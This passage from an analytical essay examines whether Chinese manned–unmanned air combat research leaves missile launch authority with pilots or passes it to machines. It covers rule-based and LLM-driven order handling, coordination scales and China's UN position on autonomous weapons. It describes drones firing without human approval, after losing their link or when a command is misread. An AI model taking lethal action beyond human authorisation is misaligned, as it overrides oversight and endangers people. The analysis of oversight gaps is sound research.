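The other approach is to use rules that people can read from the start. *Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat* (Lü, Ding and colleagues, 2026), an ambitious plan for the whole field, cites work that takes this approach. This Lü is Lü Maolong of the Air Force Engineering University, and his co-authors include a member of a Chinese military unit and Duan Haibin of Beihang, who worked on the formation schemes.

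One paper criticizes research on crewed and uncrewed air combat as fragmented and proposes a three-tier architecture. The first tier identifies what a team needs in typical kinds of air combat, including each aircraft's role and the information the aircraft exchange. The second develops the technology, and the third tests it in simulation. According to the abstract, the paper discusses five key steps in this process and demonstrates the approach on small combat tasks.

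This is a plan for organising research, and the abstract doesn't specify how it would divide authority in flight. For example, a "shooter" in the first tier could be an aircraft that carries the missile or one that decides to launch it. The abstract doesn't identify the five links or mention approval of weapons release.

Lü and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ding, Ru, Lü and Mo, whose title describes a "fully interpretable" strategy for crewed-uncrewed teams driven by SECA (state, event, condition, action) rules. Wang and colleagues describe a related system for autonomous combat beyond visual range, with 25 rules across four phases of an engagement. According to their abstract, it won more than 60 per cent of simulated fights from every direction of attack, and about 60 per cent under severe jamming. The opponents were other rule-based systems. These figures can't be compared directly with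 the 70 to 80 per cent from Shenyang, where the opponents and the teams were different.

A rule of this type might read: in the attack phase (state), when the radar locks on to an enemy (event), if the range is under 50 km and the pilot has approved (condition), launch (action). The rule requires the pilot's approval, whereas a fuzzy cognitive map that only adds up influences would treat approval as one influence among others.

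A rule in the same format can leave the pilot out. Without the condition "and the pilot has approved", the rule is just as easy to read, but the drone fires by itself. Interpretability lets a pilot or a safety inspector see who has authority over the missile, but it doesn't assign that authority. The title doesn't show whether Ding and colleagues include approval among their conditions.

### Less to do and less time to check

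These systems could plausibly reduce a pilot's workload, because saying "search to the left" takes less effort than setting a heading, a height and a radar mode, and it leaves the pilot's hands free. That benefit is still a prediction, since none of the public accounts of these combat systems reports measuring a pilot's workload. The Shenyang study has no pilot, and the language-model test stopped the clock.

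The drawback is the harm a misread order could do. A search order in Shi and colleagues' framework requires at least six answers from the language model: two to match the order and one for each of the four steps. If each answer were right 99 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all six would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The true figure could be lower, because the software presumably repeats each step's question until the step ends. A current model would very probably make fewer mistakes than one from 2024.

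A model with better language skills would still have to choose the best-fitting routine, because the matching question has no "none of these" option. The library has no routine for holding fire. If a pilot said "don't shoot at Target 2", the drone could not carry out the order, but the model would still have to return a routine's number. It might choose the launch routine, because launching missiles is the closest thing in the library to shooting.

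The authorisation step should catch that mistake, because the drone would request permission to fire at a target the pilot had just ruled out. It is less reliable for small mistakes, such as a wrong target number. If a pilot ordered an attack on Target 1 and the drone prepared to attack Target 2, the launch request would arrive when the pilot expected one, and a busy pilot might approve it without reading the number. The paper doesn't explain how the software extracts the target's number from an order.

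Aircrews guard against misheard instructions by repeating them back, and a drone could do the same by displaying "launch at Target 2" before it starts the routine. The pilot would then have two chances to notice an error but also another message to read, which is probably worthwhile only for an attack. The message is even more necessary when drones guess the pilot's target, as in the work of Hao and colleagues, because the pilot has given no order to compare with the drone's action.

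Plans for whole groups are harder to check than single orders. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues from Zhejiang University and AVIC's Chengdu design institute use general models such as GPT and DeepSeek to turn instructions and a written description of the situation into a plan for a swarm. The abstract lists explainable output as an advantage but doesn't describe how a person would approve the plan.

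Suppose such a plan has 12 assignments and a pilot needs four seconds to check each one, or 48 seconds in all. A pilot who accepts the plan after ten seconds has read only two or three assignments and approved the rest unseen. Adding a reason to every assignment would make each decision easier to judge but the whole plan slower to read. Software could shorten the check by showing only the assignments that involve weapons or differ from the last plan, provided it picks out the right ones.

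*An intelligent modeling method for aircraft formation behaviors integrating LLM technology* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn descriptions of tactics into formal behaviour models for combat simulations. A drone's library of routines could be developed the same way, so that some of the checking is done on the ground. An engineer could then find, for example, that a search leads to a missile launch by default, which a pilot would otherwise discover when the drone asked for permission to fire.

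## Whether weapons release can pass to the machine

Weapons release passes to the machine only if a person had it first. A drone that may fire without asking from the moment it takes off has that right by design, and nothing changes hands during the mission. A scheme lets the right to fire pass only if it meets three conditions:

1. Weapons release is a function of its own, separate from finding, ranking and assigning targets.
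2. It has a level, such as permission or veto.
3. That level can change during the mission.

The first condition matters because in many papers the pilot hands "attack" or "decision-making" to the drone, and either term may or may not include launching a weapon.

### How the schemes compare

| Heading | Study | Own function? | Level | Can change in flight? | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
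| Fixed with the human | Shi and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Permission | No | Full |
| Movable | Luan and colleagues, 2008 | Yes | Manual, "rarely veto" | Not ruled out | Full |
| Built into an automatic attack decision | Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | None; software always decides | No | Full |
| Built into an automatic attack decision | Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023 | No | None; automatic within range | No | Full |
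| Built into an automatic attack decision | Chen, Xu and Gao, 2017 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Abstract |
| Built into an automatic attack decision | Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Abstract |
| Not mentioned | Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2012 | – | – | – | Abstract |
| Not mentioned | Liu, Chen and Kong, 2014 | – | – | – | Full |
| Not mentioned | Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2015 | – | – | – | Abstract |
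| Not mentioned | Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024 | – | – | – | Abstract |
| Not mentioned | Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | – | Full |
| Not mentioned | Huo and Duan, 2026 | – | – | – | Abstract |
| Not mentioned | Lü Maolong and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | – | Abstract |

Only Luan and colleagues' protocol comes close to meeting all three conditions. It lets levels change in flight and doesn't exempt weapon authorisation. But "movable" is an interpretation of loose wording, because the rare veto could also be a setting that the operator chooses before take-off and that stays fixed in flight.

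In the 2023 study by Zhang, Wen and colleagues, the learned policy controls the launch command from the start. The study is therefore evidence that Chinese engineers have simulated a machine that fires weapons, but not that they have designed a way to transfer that authority from pilot to machine.

That policy came from AVIC's Shenyang design institute, while AVIC's Chengdu company co-wrote the framework that requires permission for every launch. The two teams had different aims, since one was training an algorithm and the other was designing a way for a pilot to give orders. Still, because both papers came from within AVIC, neither paper alone is good evidence of AVIC's view on who should fire.

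Seven of the 13 studies don't mention weapons release, but only the abstracts are public for five of those seven. An abstract is perhaps 200 words long, so the full paper could easily belong under another heading. Three papers by Zhong Yun's group at the Air Force Engineering University could matter more than most of those in the table. They cover allocating decisions (2016), pilot intervention (2018) and interactive decisions (2021). The table leaves them out because their titles would fit any of the four headings.

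### A coordination scale without a step for firing

The review by Zhang Honghong and colleagues includes a general scale with five levels of coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, where one might expect firing to appear even if individual studies leave it out. Two of the scale's four columns relate to authority.

| Level | What the crewed aircraft can do | What the drone can do |
|---|---|---|
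| 1 | Exchange data with the drone through a ground station | Follow a fully structured control plan |
| 2 | Receive the drone's data directly | Cope with uncertainty, and diagnose and work around its own faults |
| 3 | Control the drone's payload | Make decisions and replan its tasks as the situation changes |
| 4 | Control the drone's mission flight | Interact and coordinate with other aircraft or systems |
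| 5 | Control the drone's launch and recovery | Learn by itself and organise itself within a swarm |

The Chinese word for "launch" at level 5, *fashe*, can also mean firing a missile. Here it appears with "recovery," so level 5 refers to launching and recovering the drone itself.

Level 3 may include firing, because a payload can include weapons. A Chinese standard for unmanned systems, CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), lists mounted weapons with cameras and radars in its section on payloads. If Zhang and colleagues use the word as broadly, the crewed aircraft controls the drone's missiles from level 3 upwards. But a drone at the same level can also make decisions and replan its own tasks. It is unclear from the scale whether the pilot has to agree if the drone replans and picks a new target for its missile.

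As the level rises, the crewed aircraft controls more of the drone, and the drone can also do more by itself. Both can increase together because a capable drone can still take orders. The level alone therefore doesn't show who is in charge. At level 5, a pilot might direct the team's every movement, or the drones might organise themselves while the pilot watches.

The column for the crewed aircraft closely follows the levels of interoperability in STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for connecting drones to control stations. Zhang and colleagues cite a Chinese introduction to the standard. These levels describe which parts of a drone a station can connect to, for example whether a helicopter crew can only watch the drone's video or can also turn its camera. Firing has no separate step because the levels are defined by these connections, so the omission doesn't show what Zhang and colleagues think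 about who should fire.

Their bibliography also includes news reports of Chinese exercises. One 2022 headline, from the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, describes a drone guiding a helicopter's "fire assault". The drone finds or marks the target and the crewed helicopter attacks it, so the team can work without deciding whether a drone may fire.

### Autonomous attack at level 2

Zhang Pu and Chai Shuiping (2025) apply the five levels of automation used for self-driving cars to drones that fight alongside crewed aircraft. The news site Huanqiu carried their *PLA Daily* article, *协同作战无人机* ("Collaborative combat drones"), in December 2025.

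On this scale, level 1 drones can already carry out suicide attacks, and level 2 drones can attack by themselves when GPS is degraded. Level 4 drones give a pilot or commander tactical suggestions. Zhang Pu and Chai are ranking how advanced the software is, and flying into a fixed set of coordinates takes less intelligence than giving a pilot good advice. The order would make little sense as a ranking of authority, because a suggestion leaves the decision with a person and an autonomous attack may not.

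Because a suicide drone doesn't launch a missile, the equivalent of weapons release is the command that commits the drone to a particular target. If the drone flies to coordinates entered on the ground, a person gives that command before take-off. If it picks out a vehicle with its own camera, the software may give the command in the last few seconds of flight.

Zhang Pu and Chai write that level 2 drones still depend to some extent on an operator's control and clear instructions. A level 2 "autonomous attack" could therefore be one that an operator ordered against a named target. Level 5 drones would operate unattended throughout and complete the whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting by themselves, which for an armed drone presumably includes firing. Zhang Pu and Chai place no country at level 5, and the aircraft they name as examples are all foreign, so their article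 isn't evidence of what any Chinese drone may do.

In its most direct passage on authority, Zhang Pu and Chai predict that future drones will be able to choose quickly between fighting and not fighting, and to cope when human control fails. For this, they want designers to set up decision mechanisms for different combat situations in advance, along with rules for tolerating errors. This comes close to describing a drone that decides whether to shoot after losing its link. The source is a newspaper feature about technology that also compares future teams to characters from *Halo* and *Star Trek*, so it is poor evidence of a policy to build such a drone, though it does indicate that the military press can discuss one openly.

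### A standard for movement

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC) issued the 2025 standard, which covers how groups of unmanned vehicles plan their movements. Northwestern Polytechnical University and Beihang helped draft it. The full text is public.

The standard's example goals are places to gather, observe or pass through, and it mentions weapons only as equipment that limits which tasks suit a vehicle. Parts of it still read like preparation for an attack, since the planning software weighs a target's value, the time before a moving target escapes, and the target's influence within the opponent's network.

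The standard's rules for failure are more cautious than the 2008 protocol's instruction to execute the plan when the link fails. If the software can't find a workable new plan in time, the affected vehicle goes into a safe mode, which can mean stopping, returning or destroying itself. The system must also keep a channel through which a person can take over, remotely or on the spot, and automatic replanning pauses once they do.

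Loss of communication alone doesn't trigger the safe mode. A vehicle that is cut off keeps a safe distance from the others and continues to plan locally, and vehicles that can still reach each other may agree on a new plan. Remote takeover is meant for emergencies that include interrupted communications, but the standard is vague about how it would help in that case, since a person can't take over a drone remotely until some link to it works again.

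The document does not settle whether an isolated drone may fire. CICC limits it to planning movement and covers the overall architecture in a separate standard, so a rule on weapons would not belong in it.

### What leading authors write

In the 2024 review from Beihang and CETC, Lü Jinhu and colleagues sort teams by how independent the drones are. In a fully centralised team, the drones support the crewed aircraft. In a partly centralised one, the crewed aircraft helps the drones decide. In a team with no centre, the drones decide for themselves and work with the crewed aircraft as equals. These arrangements would give very different answers on whether a drone could decide to fire, but Lü and colleagues don't apply them to that question.

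They also describe a 2020 model of air-to-air combat by Wang Xinyao and colleagues. Headquarters makes the battle plan, a ground station plans the drones' mission, and once the aircraft reach the combat area, the crewed aircraft controls the drones in detection and attack. Most of the literature does not go as far as putting the attack under a crewed aircraft, but "controls" could still mean anything from pressing the trigger for each missile to sending a drone after a target and letting it choose when to fire.

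The passage most favourable to automation comes near the end of the review, where Lü Jinhu and colleagues write that teams relying on human decision-making will struggle to coordinate well in a hotly contested and fast-changing battle. They are arguing for more research on artificial intelligence, and their examples are a better understanding of how teams cooperate and a common way to evaluate them. The passage doesn't discuss weapons or argue that the machine should fire.

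The review's discussion of safety doesn't fill the gap. Lü Jinhu and colleagues ask how to ensure that algorithms make safe decisions, but when they call for safer teams, they mean fewer casualties and better protection for the crewed aircraft. A drone that fired too readily at anything near that aircraft might do well by that measure.

They cite a 2019 paper by Niu Yifeng, Shen Lincheng and colleagues, *Key scientific problems in cooperation control of unmanned-manned aircraft systems*, for two ideas with opposing implications for a drone's authority. The first is that combining human and machine intelligence can give a drone equal standing with a crewed aircraft. The second is that drones read a situation precisely but understand it poorly and adapt badly to new surroundings, while people understand more but tire and differ from each other. Equal standing doesn't include a right to fire,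 since two human pilots of the same rank may both need clearance from a commander. Drones' poor understanding is a reason to keep human judgement in the decision, especially when the target's identity is unclear. Niu and colleagues may draw neither conclusion.

In *Development of high performance collaborative combat UAVs*, the aircraft designer Wang Haifeng (2024) traces how the relationship between people and drones has changed. According to the abstract, he then discusses the balance between autonomy and cooperation, between distributed and concentrated forces, and between performance and cost. The abstract contains no position on weapons release, though the subject would fit naturally under autonomy and cooperation.

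### China's position at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats have addressed the question more directly than the engineers, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons its members consider especially harmful or indiscriminate. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, calls the convention's role irreplaceable and supports all work under it.

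According to the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China backed a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and proposed a narrow definition of them with five essential features. In a working paper, China (2022) distinguished unacceptable from acceptable autonomous weapons and listed the same five features as basic characteristics of the unacceptable ones.

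Two cases from the engineering papers show how much the list would cover. In one, the unmanned aircraft fires while the link works and a person can veto the shot. In the other, it fires after losing the link, at a particular radar that a person had approved as a target.

| China's criterion | Veto with a working link | Firing after link loss, with prior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Enough lethal payload | Met | Met |
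| No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not met | Arguable |
| No way to terminate the operation once it has started | Not met | Arguable |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Not met | Not met |
| Learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities | Not met unless it learns in flight | Not met unless it learns in flight |

A pilot who sent the drone out and could have stopped the shot had some control over it, even if the countdown ran out without the pilot intervening. One could argue that a veto system lacks human intervention in that case, but the criterion also mentions control and covers the whole task.

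In the link-loss case, whether a person took part depends on when the task begins. Someone did if it begins with the order to attack the radar, but not if it begins with the drone's approach after the link has failed. Whether the operation can be terminated is just as uncertain. No order to stop can reach the drone while the link is down, but the link might return. The approval might also lapse after ten minutes, in which case a simple timer could be enough for a designer to say that the operation can end.

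It is much harder to argue that an unmanned wingman meets the criterion of indiscriminate killing. A drone sent to attack one radar isn't attacking regardless of the target, even if it makes a mistake. Few air forces would want a weapon that meets this criterion, because it would be as dangerous to their own side as to the enemy.

Whether the ban covers a system therefore depends on how many of the five criteria the system has to meet. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, interprets the criteria as cumulative, so a system that lacks any one of them falls outside the ban. On that interpretation, China's criteria would ban neither the veto system nor the link-loss shot. The Shenyang policy chooses both the target and the moment to fire, but the criteria probably wouldn't ban it either, provided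 that engineers stopped its training before the flight.

China's wording leaves a little doubt, because it says that the characteristics should include the five but are "not limited to" them. If a system must have all the characteristics to be unacceptable, adding any more narrows the ban further. If one were enough, every ordinary missile would be unacceptable because it is lethal, which can't be the intention. A third reading is that a system is unacceptable if it is lethal and has any one of the other four characteristics, which would cover a drone that nobody can stop. This is possible but fits poorly with the 2018 proposal, in which the features together formed a definition.

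Systems outside the ban would still be regulated. The Lieber Institute describes a second tier of rules in China's approach, which calls for "appropriate" human involvement, and notes that China repeatedly says systems must stay "always under human control". This tier sounds looser than the ban but could be stricter about shots fired after the link is lost, because it is hard to call a drone "always" under human control when no human can reach it. A defender could reply that a person exercised control by giving approval and setting limits beforehand. Whether that is enough depends largely on what counts as "appropriate".

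The UN's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), in which China takes part, uses a broader description. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A veto drone fits this more easily than it fits China's list, because it can do all three if the pilot stays silent. The link-loss shot fits less well if a person selected the radar, but if the drone switched to another radar after losing contact, it would also have selected the target. Fitting the description wouldn't make a weapon illegal, and the group won't treat any part of the text as agreed until all of it is.

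### What silence can show

Many researchers may leave out the decision to fire because they assume a person makes it. Some evidence supports this. Luan and colleagues normally give weapon authorisation to the commander and operator, Shi and colleagues require permission for every launch, and China's diplomats speak of human control. An engineer who has worked under such a rule for years may see no need to repeat it in a paper on formation flying.

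There is also some support for the opposite view, that the research leaves firing open to automation. The 2008 rule has an exception, the 2014 method leaves unspecified whether its mandatory step covers firing, and the limits of the 2017 model's attack decision are unclear. None of the three clearly reserves firing for a person, though each was a good place to do so.

Both arguments rest on what some authors wrote. The other authors' silence adds very little, because a paper on formations or task allocation would probably leave out firing whether its author assumed a human decision or was open to automation. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 90 per cent of authors who assume a human decision leave the subject out, as do 80 per cent of those open to automation. If the two attitudes were thought equally likely beforehand, one paper that omits the subject would raise the chance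 that its author assumes a human decision to 53 per cent. Seven such papers would raise it to about 70 per cent if all seven authors shared one attitude but wrote independently. Swapping the two rates would change that 70 per cent to 30. Several of the papers also come from the same university, so they aren't fully independent.

Secrecy weakens the inference further, because a military would be especially likely to keep its rules on who may fire out of journals. A team with a strict rule might have to publish the same paper about routes and formations as a team with a permissive one.

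Leaving approval for weapons release out of a paper has a practical effect, even though the omission is weak evidence of what the researchers think. If another team built the task planner by Zhou and colleagues into a drone and connected its attack tasks directly to the missile, the software wouldn't wait for approval, because nobody had programmed that step.
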